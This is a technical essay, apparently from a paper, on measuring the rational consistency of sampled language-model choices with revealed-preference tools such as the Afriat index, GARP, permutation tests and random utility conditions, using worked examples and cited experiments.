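Suppose a system has the utility function a + b/4 for a units of good 1 and b units of good 2, so one unit of good 1 is worth four units of good 2. Its income is always 1. At prices (1/2, 1) it buys (2, 0), and at prices (1, 1/2) it buys (1, 0). Each is the best bundle it can afford at those prices. But with probability 0.05 it slips at the first prices and buys (0.4, 0.8) instead. It never slips at the second prices. We call this behavior the slip policy.

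Without a slip, the first bundle would cost 2 at the second prices, which is more than the system's budget, so there is no contradiction and the index is 1. With a slip, the two choices are those in Echenique's example, and the index is 0.8. The average index is therefore 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99.

In a pooled dataset, one slip is enough to lower the index to 0.8, because it forms a contradictory cycle with any copy of (1, 0). The probability of no slip in n draws is 0.95ⁿ, so the expected index of the pooled dataset is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95ⁿ:

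| Draws per budget | Probability of at least one slip | Expected index of the pooled dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.990 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.955 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.872 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.801 |

Every row uses the same policy. The average answers give a third result, an index of 1, because the average bundle at the first prices, (1.92, 0.04), would cost 1.94 at the second prices.

On average, the slips waste 1.75% of the system's spending, which none of these numbers measures. The system's utility function values (0.4, 0.8) at 0.6, the same as 0.6 units of good 1, which would have cost only 0.3. Each slip therefore wastes 70% of a budget, and slips occur in one of 20 choices at the first prices and never at the second.

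### Pooling finds the worst combination

A fall like the one from 0.99 to 0.8 can happen in other examples too, because the index is the minimum over all cycles of each cycle's largest cost ratio, and pooling adds cycles. All draws for one budget have the same prices and income, so the ratio for a step to another bundle doesn't depend on which of these draws the step starts from. If a cycle passes through the same budget twice, we can therefore cut it into two shorter cycles that use only ratios from the original, so neither has a larger maximum. We therefore need to consider only cycles that pass through each budget at most once, and these use at most one draw per budget.

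The index of a pooled dataset is the lowest index of any dataset we could make by picking one sampled answer for each budget. With 20 draws for each of 25 budgets, there are 20²⁵ such datasets, or about 3 × 10³². Warshall's algorithm finds the lowest index without listing them, in about 125 million operations for the 500 observations.

Every combination of answers the policy can produce will eventually appear if sampling continues. The index of the pooled dataset therefore falls towards that of the worst combination, however rare it is. The probability of a slip affects only how long this takes. A slip that occurs once in 1,000 answers has an even chance of appearing within about 700 draws and a 95% chance within about 3,000.

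The worst combination may not depend on which language model we test. Buchanan and Foster note that softmax gives every token a positive probability at any positive temperature, so every valid answer will turn up if we sample for long enough. At the slip policy's two sets of prices, the worst possible answers are (0, 1) and then (1, 0), which give an index of 0.5. With enough draws, every language model's worst combination would approach that index. Some software prevents this by discarding the least likely tokens before sampling, but then the result depends on the cut-off.

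The effect is large enough to matter in existing experiments. In Chen and colleagues' questions about risk, GPT-3.5's index averaged 0.998 over 100 runs. Five of those runs violated GARP, and since the other 95 each scored 1, the five must have averaged about 0.96. Pooling all 2,500 answers would give an index no higher than the lowest of those five.

### A coin toss between two tastes

The mixture policy has no usual behaviour from which it departs. For each choice it tosses a fair coin between two tastes, which are those of Alice and Bob in Echenique's example. With the first taste it spends 10% of its income on good 1 and 90% on good 2, and with the second it does the reverse. Its income is 1 and the prices are (1/3, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). The four combinations are equally likely:

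| Bundle at (1/3, 1) | Bundle at (1/2, 1/2) | Cost of the second bundle at the first prices | Cost of the first bundle at the second prices | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.9) | (0.2, 1.8) | 1.87 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (2.7, 0.1) | (0.2, 1.8) | 1.87 | 1.4 | 1 |
| (2.7, 0.1) | (1.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 |

The average index is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. If draws are pooled, the data will probably contain both contradictory choices after only a few draws, which lowers the index. The expected index is 0.812 with five draws per budget and 0.8 to several decimals with 20.

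The average answers are (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). Each splits spending evenly between the goods, as a buyer with the utility function a × b would, so their index is 1 despite the switching. The same would happen at any prices, because the average of two fixed spending shares is also a fixed share.

The table below compares the slip policy with the mixture policy. The last two rows use other measures, computed on a large pooled dataset with the same number of draws for each budget.

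| Measure | Slip policy | Mixture policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average index | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pooled dataset, 20 draws per budget | 0.872 | 0.800 |
| Pooled dataset, limit with many draws | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Index of the average answers | 1 | 1 |
| Houtman-Maks index, pooled | 0.975 | 0.75 |
| Varian's mean efficiency, pooled | 0.9875 | 0.95 |

With enough draws, the Afriat index of the pooled dataset can't distinguish a system that errs occasionally from one that has no settled taste. The Houtman-Maks index and Varian's index still can, because they depend on how many observations cause violations. To make the data consistent, we would have to drop only the slips for the slip policy, which are 2.5% of all observations, but a quarter of the observations for the mixture policy. Both indices are NP-hard to compute, though, and a pooled dataset can contain thousands of observations.

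We can also sort pooled data into groups. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) divides consumers into groups whose pooled purchases satisfy GARP, so one utility function fits everyone in a group. If we sort draws the same way, both policies need two groups. One group contains nearly all of the slip policy's draws, while the mixture policy's second group must contain at least a quarter of its draws.

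### When the average answer is the right one to test

Averaging the answers can hide even pure noise. A buyer who picks a uniformly random point on each budget line spends, on average, half her income on each of two goods, so her average answers satisfy GARP. Yet the random buyers that Chen and colleagues simulated had an average index of about 0.72.

Averaging the answers can also lower the index. Suppose a policy chooses (0.4, 0.8) or (0, 1) with equal chance at prices (1/2, 1), and (0.8, 0.4) or (1, 0) with equal chance at prices (1, 1/2). Every combination of one answer at each set of prices is contradictory. The index averages 0.725 across these combinations, but is only 0.65 for the average answers. The index of the average answers can't fall below that of the worst combination, which is 0.5 here, because at any prices an average bundle costs at least as much as the cheapest bundle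 in the average.

Testing the average bundle is right for a consumer whose budget limits only her average spending, so that she can spend more on one trip and less on another. Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck (2021), in *Revealed statistical consumer theory*, model her as choosing a probability distribution over bundles. They prove that her choices are consistent with maximising some non-satiated utility function over distributions if and only if her average bundles satisfy GARP, so the test doesn't depend on any other feature of the distributions.

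This suits an AI agent that restocks a kitchen on a monthly allowance, since its owner cares mainly about what arrives over the month, but it doesn't suit the task of dividing 100 points, where every answer has to stay within the budget. The mixture policy's average bundle at the first prices, (1.5, 0.5), costs exactly 1 at the second prices and so counts as affordable. But half the draws behind that average are (2.7, 0.1), which costs 1.4 at the second prices and exceeds the budget of 1.

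The same issue comes up in experiments on rats, pigeons and monkeys. *Making sense of monkey business* (Allen, Dziewulski and Rehbeck, 2022) reports that most of this research has tested whether average choices are rational. Such a test can miss an animal that switches between two tastes.

### Asking the same question twice

The Afriat index can't detect randomness when the same question is repeated, although repeating a question is the simplest way to look for it. Two different answers to one budget cost the same, so each is revealed at least as good as the other. *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) notes that GARP allows a cycle in which every bundle costs exactly the previous budget. Under GARP, then, the two answers count as equally good.

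A model could give 1,000 random answers to a single budget question and still score 1. With several budgets, randomness lowers the index only if an answer for one budget conflicts with an answer for another.

Houthakker's strong axiom of revealed preference is stricter than GARP. According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, the strong axiom describes demand with a single answer per budget, whereas GARP allows a set of answers. Two different answers to the same budget would violate the strong axiom, so almost any sampled language model would fail it, whether its answers varied between 50 and 51 points or between 0 and 100.

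A direct measure of disagreement, such as how often two draws differ, works better. That rate is 9.5% for the slip policy at the first prices and 50% for the mixture policy at either set of prices. The average difference in spending shares would also show how far apart the answers are. A tester can report either figure alongside the index.

Andrews's lemma on ties requires new prices for every observation, so repeated budgets also violate its conditions. The lemma's conclusion still holds if the distinct budgets meet the conditions, because we can remove any step between two answers to the same budget and still have a cycle. The remaining steps link different budgets, where ties have probability zero.

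### More budgets and more draws

The average index avoids the problem of pooling, but it still depends on the length of the test. Suppose a tester asks about the slip policy's first budget 24 times, with tiny changes in the prices, and about the second budget once. The policy now has 24 chances to slip in each run, and its average index falls from 0.99 to about 0.86. The mixture policy's average index falls from 0.95 to about 0.80 in a similar test with 12 questions near one of its budgets and 13 near the other.

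The number of draws can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one system always gives the same answers and has an index of 0.9. In a pooled dataset, the slip policy has a higher expected index than this system with up to 13 draws per budget, and a lower one with 14 or more. A report should therefore state the budgets and the number of draws alongside each score, and two scores are comparable only if both match.

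Short tests, by contrast, can miss irrationality. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2022), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, point out that someone whose ten grocery purchases satisfy GARP may still be irrational, because ten observations may be too few to reveal it. They show that if choices are a fixed and fairly smooth function of prices, and only the prices are random, enough observations will reveal any departure from rationality above a given size.

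If a consumer's choices follow a fixed pattern, a longer test measures that pattern more accurately. With a sampled model, a longer test also picks up more inconsistencies that arise by chance, and the index doesn't separate the two effects. Running the same test at temperature 0 removes most of these chance inconsistencies, but it also changes the policy we are measuring.

Testers can make scores comparable by using a standard number of budgets, drawing one answer per budget, and averaging the scores over many runs. A tester who already has a large pool of independent answers can assemble these runs by picking one answer per budget at random. With 100 answers for each of 25 budgets, she can assemble as many runs as she likes.

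*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) compares using extra calls to repeat questions with using them to ask new ones, for the average score on coding benchmarks. For a fixed number of generations, one run per problem gives the most precise average if new problems cost nothing. Repeating problems becomes better when writing and checking a new one costs more than about 3.5 generations. Budget questions cost almost nothing to make, so it is better to use new prices for each run if we want an average over many possible budgets. The new budgets must go into new runs so that every run has the same length.

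### What bootstrapping can and can't do

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data we have. It works for the average index if we resample whole runs. For the slip policy with one draw per budget, the index of a single run has a standard deviation of 0.044, so the mean of 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.004. A bootstrap would usually give a similar standard error.

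The bootstrap fails for the index of a pooled dataset. Every resampled dataset contains only answers we have already seen, so its index can't be lower than the one we observed. But the unknown index of the worst possible combination of answers can't be higher than the observed one, so the bootstrap's range of uncertainty extends in the wrong direction.

If we draw 20 answers per budget from the slip policy, there is a 36% chance that none of them is a slip. In that case, the pooled dataset and every bootstrap sample have an index of 1, which makes the result look exact. If exactly one of the 20 is a slip, about 64% of the bootstrap samples contain it and score 0.8, and the rest score 1. That spread shows how often a sample of this size would include the slip if it occurred 5% of the time, but not whether a rarer and worse answer exists.

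The bootstrap has a milder form of the same problem with the average index. If each run had a 0.5% chance of a slip, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in 100 runs, in which case the bootstrap would again give an index of 1 with no uncertainty.

We can still put a limit on how common the unseen answers are. If an answer hasn't appeared in 20 independent draws, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below 14%. After 100 draws the limit is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. These limits apply to the probability of a slip, not to how far it would lower the index.

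*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in models that rarely fail a benchmark. Its method searches for the kinds of question a model fails most often, asks more of them, and reweights the results. This takes about a tenth as many answers as uniform sampling for a confidence interval of the same width. A tester could similarly search for the prices at which a model slips most often. Reweighting would then give a good estimate of how often the model slips, but it can't correct an estimate of the worst case.

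### Retesting the same people

Human choices vary too, so economists can check whether a person who takes the test twice gets similar scores. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, combined their own experiments with published data, covering over 1,600 participants. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people. By the standard they used, reliability is poor below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and good from 0.75 up.

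In a preregistered study, 148 people divided hypothetical money between themselves and their best friend. Each person made 40 choices in each of three formats, then repeated them all in a second session. The retest correlations for the Afriat index were 0.515 when people picked a point on a diagram, 0.497 when they chose from a list of five bundles and 0.434 when they moved a slider. For the Houtman-Maks index, the retest correlations ranged from 0.343 to 0.640. Scores agreed even less across formats, with correlations for the Afriat index of 0.408 in the first session and 0.372 in the second.

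About five months later, 97 of the participants repeated the diagram task. The correlation between the two occasions was 0.511, so the delay made little difference. Nitsch and colleagues split each person's 25 choices from the large Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues in half. The correlation between the halves was no higher, at 0.503.

Nitsch and colleagues attribute the low reliability mainly to a lack of variation between participants, most of whom were highly consistent. The group's average score predicted a person's second score about twice as well as that person's own first score did. When participants could revise some of their choices, neither their consistency nor the reliability improved, which suggests that careless mistakes weren't the main cause.

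Their other argument is that each person's scores varied little between measurements. For sessions of at least 20 choices, the typical variation was 15% of the score for the Afriat index and 5% for the Houtman-Maks index. A variation of 15% is far larger than most of the differences between people that economists want to explain, though it may be small by the standards of psychology. We would also expect the Afriat index to vary more, because a single choice can determine it. The researchers call their explanation tentative.

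### Models bunched near 1

The same problem is worse for language models. In the baseline of *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, five of the eight averages were at least 0.994. When the true differences are this small, a little noise can determine the ranking.

A slip policy with a 5% chance of a slip has an average index of 0.99, and one with a 2% chance has an average of 0.996. If we run each policy once, their indices tie 93% of the time. We would need about 300 runs of each to separate the averages by two standard errors.

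Unlike a person, a model can be run 300 times. In the preregistered study, the number of participants who reported being very tired rose from 10 after the first session to 29 after the second, whereas a model in a new conversation has no memory of the earlier questions. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* calculated that 24 runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01 in choices about risk, and 18 in payments to a stranger, and it used 100. The required number is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so detecting 0.001 would take about 2,400 runs for risk. These figures depend on the spread of GPT-3.5's scores, and a model with rarer but larger slips could need more runs.

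More runs reduce the noise but don't widen the differences between models. A gap of 0.001 may be real but still not help anyone choose between them. Nitsch and colleagues suggest using harder decisions or time pressure to make people's scores differ more. Putting all 25 questions in one prompt has already done this for language models' scores.

### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

If a model answers with a single letter, a tester with access to its token probabilities can read the probability of every option from one pass through the network. For the slip policy, she would see 95% and 5%, while 20 sampled answers would include no slip more than a third of the time.

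Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, extend this to models that write some text before answering. They let the model write until it is about to name an option, then record the probability of each option at that point. These probabilities depend on the text so far. If the model has just praised one brand of diapers, it will probably choose that brand. One run is no longer enough, so they average the probabilities over several.

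The average recorded probability of a choice provably has the same expected value as that choice's share of sampled answers, as long as the software samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities (a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded). The average's variance is also provably never higher, and it is lower unless the preceding text already determines the choice. In an experiment on how a model's simulated purchases respond to prices, recording probabilities gave sufficiently accurate estimates with about a twentieth of the computation.

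If we draw one answer per budget, independently, the average index is a weighted sum over every possible combination of answers. Each combination's index is weighted by the product of its answers' probabilities. The average is therefore a smooth function of those probabilities, so Sun and Zhang's guarantees, which cover smooth functions, should apply to it. With 25 budgets and 11 options each, there are too many combinations to add up, but the tester can estimate the average by simulating as many runs as she wants from the recorded probabilities, without calling the model again.

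The index of the average answers is continuous but has kinks where a different cost ratio starts to determine it. At these kinks, estimates based on token probabilities still approach the right value, but the proof that they are at least as precise as estimates from sampled answers doesn't apply.

The limit of the pooled index depends only on which answers are possible, so an answer with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as one with a probability of 50%. A tester could ignore answers below some probability threshold. For the slip policy, a threshold of 1% gives a limit of 0.8 and a threshold of 10% gives a limit of 1, and there is no theoretical reason to prefer either threshold.

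The method also works only for models whose probabilities a tester can read. A model that normally reasons for several pages before buying anything may have quite different probabilities when it has to answer at once with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster compare this forced answer to fast, intuitive thinking in people. An option's position in the list can also change its probability, so a tester should average over several orders before attributing the result to the bundles.

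## Testing whether a value shows more than chance or noise

An Afriat index of 0.95 can be high or low, depending on what random choices would score on the same budgets. If a buyer splits her income between two goods at random, with every split equally likely, her index averages 0.98 on the two budgets in Echenique's example. Random buyers averaged about 0.72 on the 25 budgets in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A score of 0.95 is below the random average on the first set of budgets and far above it on the second.

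### Power and predictive success

A revealed preference test has high power if random choices usually fail it. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes the standard measure of power, which Stephen Bronars introduced in 1987. The researcher generates many datasets by picking random points on the budget lines, and the power is the fraction of these datasets that violate GARP.

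On Echenique's two budgets, a random buyer violates GARP only if she spends less than a third of her income on good 1 at the first prices and more than two thirds on it at the second. Each happens a third of the time, so the test's power is 1/9, or about 11%, and passing it is almost no evidence of consistency.

Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford combined power with the share of real datasets that pass:

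predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power).

Predictive success lies between −1 and 1, and a value near 0 means that real choices pass about as often as random ones. If 95 of 100 language models passed on Echenique's budgets, their predictive success would be only 0.95 − 0.89 = 0.06.

The test's power depends on how the random choices are generated. In 2002, James Andreoni and John Miller built artificial participants by drawing each choice from those that real participants had made on the same budget, rather than picking points on the budget line. Chen and colleagues built their mixed datasets the same way. GPT-3.5's pass rate on the questions about risk was 0.95. At least 95% of the mixtures of different people's choices violated GARP, so at most 5% passed, and GPT-3.5's predictive success against them is at least 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. GPT-3.5's own runs were so alike that about 92% of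 their mixtures passed, so its predictive success against those is only 0.95 − 0.92 = 0.03. A model's own answers are a poor source of random choices if the model is consistent across conversations.

Predictive success also describes a group of datasets. It can't tell us whether one particular system's score is better than chance.

### Where 0.95 and 0.90 come from

Many studies call a buyer approximately rational if her index is above some threshold. The most common threshold, 0.95, goes back to Varian, who wrote that he chose it "perhaps for sentimental reasons". Elsewhere, he suggested 5% as a reasonable limit for small violations because it is the "magic number" of significance tests. But the 5% here is a share of a budget, not the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis. A random buyer facing Echenique's two budgets has a 91% chance of scoring at least 0.95.

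The threshold of 0.90 has a better justification. Choi, Fisman, Gale and Kariv used it in a 2007 experiment because most random datasets on their budgets scored lower, as Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues explain in *Are consumers rational?* (2021). Other studies have used the same threshold, but this reasoning doesn't apply to different budgets.

### Shuffling the choices

*Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?* (Cherchye and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed threshold with a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the buyer chooses at random, and the test rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong.

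The test describes each bundle by its ray, the proportions in which it contains the goods. The ray of (0.4, 0.8) is (1/3, 2/3), because a third of the units are good 1. A random consumer draws a ray from some distribution, without regard to prices or income, and buys as much as she can afford in those proportions. The distribution can be anything, as long as it is the same for every budget and the draws are independent.

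If she chooses this way, her rays could equally well have come in any other order. The test uses this fact:

1. Compute the Afriat index of the real dataset.
2. Find the ray of each bundle.
3. Shuffle the rays over the budgets. If ray r lands on a budget with prices p and income m, the new bundle is m r/(p·r).
4. Compute the index of the shuffled dataset, and repeat for every possible order.
5. The p-value is the share of all orders, including the real one, whose index is at least as high as the real one.

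In Echenique's example, the rays are (1/3, 2/3) and (1, 0). Swapping them gives choices of (2, 0) at the first prices and (0.5, 1) at the second, which satisfy GARP. The real order has an index of 0.8 and the swapped order has an index of 1. Both are at least 0.8, so the p-value is 1. If the buyer had made the swapped choices, her index would have been 1 but the p-value would still have been 1/2, so two observations are too few to rule out chance.

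Cherchye and colleagues give an example with nine observations and two goods, in which the index is 0.984, high enough that most economists would call the buyer rational without running a test. The nine rays can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and 2.49% of those orders give an index of at least 0.984. The p-value is therefore 0.0249, and the test rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

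There are about 10²⁵ ways to order 25 budgets, so the researchers draw 10,000 orders at random rather than using all of them. Each shuffled dataset has as many observations as the real one, so the test accounts for the index falling as a questionnaire gets longer. If the test uses every order, the probability of wrongly rejecting random choice never exceeds the chosen level, however small the dataset.

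To see how often the test detects consistent behaviour, they simulated 100 datasets for each combination of observations, goods and minimum index. These are the shares in which the test rejected random choice at the 5% level:

| Observations | 2 goods, index at least 0.99 | 2 goods, index at least 0.90 | 8 goods, index at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 0% | 15% |
| 8 | 22% | 7% | 75% |
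| 10 | 63% | 39% | 90% |
| 14 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The standard 25 questions should therefore be enough, at least if their prices vary as much as those in the simulations. The rejection rate also provably approaches 100% as observations accumulate, provided that the buyer approximately maximises a utility function and the prices vary enough.

More goods make the test stronger when the random buyer chooses quantities in random proportions, although random spending over many goods rarely violates GARP. Someone who spreads her spending evenly buys more units of cheaper goods, as a sensible buyer would. Choosing quantities in random proportions doesn't favour cheaper goods, so the resulting choices are easier to tell apart from a utility maximiser's.

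### High scores with weak evidence

The test can fail to reject random choice even when the raw index is high. Cherchye and colleagues applied it to the grocery purchases of 494 American consumers over two years, grouped into four-week periods. The average index was 0.95 and the median 0.97, but the test rejected random choice for only 30% of the consumers at the 5% level and 10% at the 1% level, because for most of them shuffled purchases often scored just as high.

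In an experiment on sharing money, 76 people each made 50 choices between keeping and giving. The test rejected random choice at the 1% level for 72% of them. An experimenter can vary prices far more than a supermarket does, which probably explains much of the difference.

A lower index can come with stronger evidence against random choice. The researchers repeated the grocery test with a stricter theory, in which utility is the value of the goods plus the money left over. The median index fell to 0.84, but the share of consumers for whom the test rejected random choice at the 1% level rose from 10% to 24%. This is because the stricter theory fits real purchases less well, but fits shuffled purchases even less well.

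### The random consumer has preferences too

Cherchye and colleagues point out that their random consumer is also a utility maximiser of a kind. They imagine two people who share a home and toss a coin each week to decide who shops. One always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and the other buys one unit of cereal for every two of milk. Both have fixed-proportion (Leontief) preferences, so extra cereal is worthless to them without more milk. Each shopper always makes the best possible purchase by their own preferences, but the household as a whole is a random consumer.

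The same is true of every random consumer in the test. For any ray, some fixed-proportion utility function makes the bundle on that ray the best choice at all prices. So drawing a random ray is the same as drawing a random utility function and maximising it exactly, which economists call a random utility model. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a system lacks preferences. Tests of random utility itself need information about choice probabilities.

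A language model that always buys equal amounts of both goods has an index of 1. All its rays are the same, so shuffling them changes nothing and the p-value is also 1. The test therefore can't distinguish this model from a random consumer whose distribution contains a single ray. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such preferences from their definition of an approximate maximiser by requiring that more of any good always be better.

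They add that one could shuffle shares of spending instead of rays, although their results on power rely on rays. Shuffling shares would give a p-value of 1 to a model that always splits its points evenly, another rule that scores a perfect 1 on the index. It would also count the mixture policy as a random consumer, because a coin toss determines that policy's spending shares regardless of prices. Simple rules like these are common in language models, so a tester should look at the answers before choosing what to shuffle.

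### Thirty-nine models on moral questions

*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2024) applied a close variant of the test to 39 models available in October 2024. The models rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements said that it is morally acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, to let machines make moral decisions if they are more efficient, to use personal data without consent for the benefit of society, to risk harm to a few to save many, and to restrict people's autonomy for the general welfare.

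Ordinary budgets wouldn't work because more agreement isn't always better. After one round without restrictions, Seror gave each model 160 rounds in which it could only choose among certain combinations of answers. Each round started from one corner of the scale, such as 0 on every statement, and set a price for each step away from it. One statement cost 2 per step and the other four cost 1, and the total had to be exactly 12. Starting from all zeros, for example, a model could answer 2 on everything, because 2 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 12. There are 32 corners and five choices of which statement costs 2, which makes 160 rounds. If the model's unrestricted answer was within budget from a corner, Seror used the opposite corner, so that this answer would always be further away than the budget allowed.

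The models chose from 100 combinations drawn at random from those that cost 12, because they made too many arithmetic errors when calculating their own answers. Seror then generated 1,000 random datasets for each model by picking uniformly from the same lists, and computed the share whose index was at least as high as the model's. Unlike shuffling, this method assumes one particular kind of random choice. That assumption suits the experiment in one respect, because some models picked "Option 1" round after round, which amounts to choosing at random when the options are in random order.

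An experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet passed at the 1% level. Five more models passed at the 5% level and another two at the 10% level, so 30 of the 39 didn't pass at any of these levels. The highest index was 0.417. Seror warns against taking these low values at face value, because a model's preferred combination was often missing from its list, so even a perfect maximiser could have violated GARP.

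The results show that the index means little without a comparison. Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-4o both scored 0.333, but the p-value was 0.045 for Llama and 0.301 for GPT-4o. The models saw different random lists, and Llama gave no valid answer in 11 rounds.

If all 39 models had answered at random, we would expect about two to pass at the 5% level. Seven passed, which is probably too many to be chance alone, but one or two of them may well have passed by chance. Keeping the risk of any false pass below 5% across 39 tests would require a p-value below about 0.0013 for each pass. No model would meet that threshold, since the lowest p-value was 0.006. Oddly, Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, passed, while Llama 3.1 405B had a p-value of 0.883.

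Passing also only shows that a model did better than uniform choice. Seror estimated that the models passing at the 5% level preferred answers near the middle of the scale, between 2.2 and 3.06. A model whose very noisy answers tended towards the middle might beat uniform choice without having stable moral preferences.

### An exact maximiser with noise

We can also start from the opposite hypothesis, that the system maximises a utility function exactly and the contradictions come from errors in the observed quantities. Varian proposed a test of this hypothesis in 1985, which Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain. The test assumes that the true quantity of each good is the observed quantity times 1 + ε, where the errors ε are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ². The null hypothesis is that the true quantities satisfy GARP.

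With T observations and N goods, the sum of the squared errors divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with TN degrees of freedom. Nobody observes the errors, so Varian finds the smallest errors that would make the data satisfy GARP. Let M be the sum of their squares. If the null hypothesis is true, the real errors also make the data satisfy GARP, so their squares can't add up to less than M. The test rejects exact maximisation when

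M/σ² > c,

where c is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution. It rejects a true hypothesis in at most 5% of cases, and usually in fewer.

For Echenique's two observations, the smallest correction raises both quantities in the first bundle by about 6% and lowers the second bundle by about 15%, which gives M ≈ 0.03. With four degrees of freedom, c is 9.49, so the test rejects exact maximisation only if σ is below about 5.7%. If the buyer's quantities are typically off by 10%, noise can easily explain the contradiction.

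σ is usually unknown, so Varian suggested reporting the cut-off, here 5.7%, and letting readers judge whether the real errors are larger. A later test by Barry Jones and David Edgerton is easier to compute, but it rejects even less often and also requires knowing the distribution of the errors.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2017), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, avoid this requirement. They assume only a condition on averages (moments), such as errors averaging zero. Their test checks whether errors that meet this condition could make the data consistent with exact maximisation. It pools data from many people and allows their preferences to differ.

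They applied the test to an experiment in which most participants had violated GARP. The test didn't reject exact maximisation when they assumed that participants misperceived the prices, but strongly rejected it when they assumed that participants saw the prices correctly and made slips in entering their choices. The choices were the same in both cases, so the result depended on the assumed source of the errors.

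If we applied this test to a language model, separate runs could take the place of people. But because the test allows each person to have different preferences, it would not detect a model that followed different utility functions in different runs.

### Measuring a language model's noise

With a language model, we can estimate σ, the standard deviation of the noise, by asking each question several times in new conversations. Repeating 25 questions 20 times each would give σ to within about 3%, if the noise were normal and equally large for every budget. Economists rarely have such data on people, because a person would remember her earlier answers.

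Neither condition is likely to hold. A model's answers cluster on round numbers and at the ends of the budget line. At the first prices, for instance, the slip policy spends either 100% or 20% of its income on good 1, and the standard deviation is 17 percentage points. At the second prices, its spending does not vary. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as at the first prices would put spending on good 1 above 100% about two fifths of the time. Varian also assumes that errors are independent across goods, but a model that has to allocate exactly 100 points must give less to one good to give more to the other.

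Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, uses a noise model that fits the slip policy better. Each observed choice has a fixed probability of being a random error, and is otherwise the choice of a perfectly consistent buyer. Correct choices never contradict each other, so any two choices that do must include at least one error. Dembo used this to estimate error rates in an experiment on risk, and found that half of the 47 participants had rates between 5% and 14.5%. The method assumes that fewer than half of all choices are errors.

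A more serious doubt is whether the errors average out to zero around the choice that best fits the system's preferences. Repeating a question shows how much the answers vary around their own average, but not whether that average matches this choice. For example, repetition would have revealed little about GPT-3.5's contradictions under the reversed wording of prices, because they probably came from a systematic misreading.

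Variation between answers may also be inconsistency rather than noise. The mixture policy spends either 10% or 90% of its income on good 1, with equal probability. If we treated this variation as error, we would conclude that the policy maximises a × b, which means spending 50% on each good, and that its errors have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. With noise that large, Varian's test would never reject exact maximisation on the two budgets used for that policy. Our estimate of the variation would be accurate, but we would have counted the inconsistency we wanted to measure as noise.

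### Opposite verdicts on one score

Suppose the nine choices with an index of 0.984 came from a language model that always gives the same answer to the same question. The shuffling test rejects random choice at the 5% level, so a researcher whose null hypothesis was random choice would report evidence of approximately rational behaviour. A researcher whose null hypothesis was exact maximisation would reject rationality, because the choices violate GARP and the model's answers contain no noise that could explain the violation.

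The verdicts are reversed for Echenique's two choices, which have an index of 0.8, if the noise has a standard deviation of 10%. The shuffling test can't reject random choice, because the p-value is 1. Varian's test can't reject exact maximisation either, because M/σ² is about 3, well below the critical value of 9.49. Two observations are too few to show that the buyer is random or that she is rational. Researchers who treated a failure to reject a hypothesis as support for it would reach opposite conclusions, depending on which test they used.

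A tester should rule out random choice before claiming that a model has stable preferences, and rule out noise before claiming that its preferences are incoherent. With enough answers, the tester could probably reject both hypotheses for most language models, since few choose entirely at random and few are perfectly consistent. The p-values would then no longer help to compare models, and the size of the contradictions would matter more.

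## Standards of coherence for choice probabilities

Afriat's index is computed from definite choices, but a system that samples its answers has a probability for every possible choice. Several standards of coherence apply directly to these probabilities. They rank the slip policy and the mixture policy differently, and choosing by a fair coin toss is perfectly rational under one standard and as irrational as possible under another.

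### Random utility

In a random utility model, the chooser maximises a utility function drawn at random for each choice. The utility functions can be of any kind, but their probabilities must be the same for every budget. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2016) apply the model to a population of households, each with its own tastes. The same mathematics describes a single system that draws a new utility function for each choice.

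In 1991, McFadden and Richter found a necessary and sufficient condition for choice probabilities to be consistent with some random utility model. Kitamura and Stoye built a statistical test of this condition that works for several goods.

The simplest case has two budgets whose lines cross. Let p be the probability that the choice from the first budget would have cost strictly less than the income in the second. Let q be the same probability with the budgets reversed. Now imagine applying each possible utility function to both budgets. No function can produce both kinds of choice, because each bundle would have to rank strictly above the other. So the probability that a randomly drawn function produces one or the other is p + q, and since no probability exceeds 1,

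p + q ≤ 1.

The condition is also sufficient, as long as the bundle where the lines cross has probability zero. Maximizing a utility function can lead to a choice inside the other budget from the first budget only, from the second only, or from neither. Giving these three patterns the weights p, q and 1 − p − q reproduces the observed probabilities, and the weights are valid whenever p + q ≤ 1.

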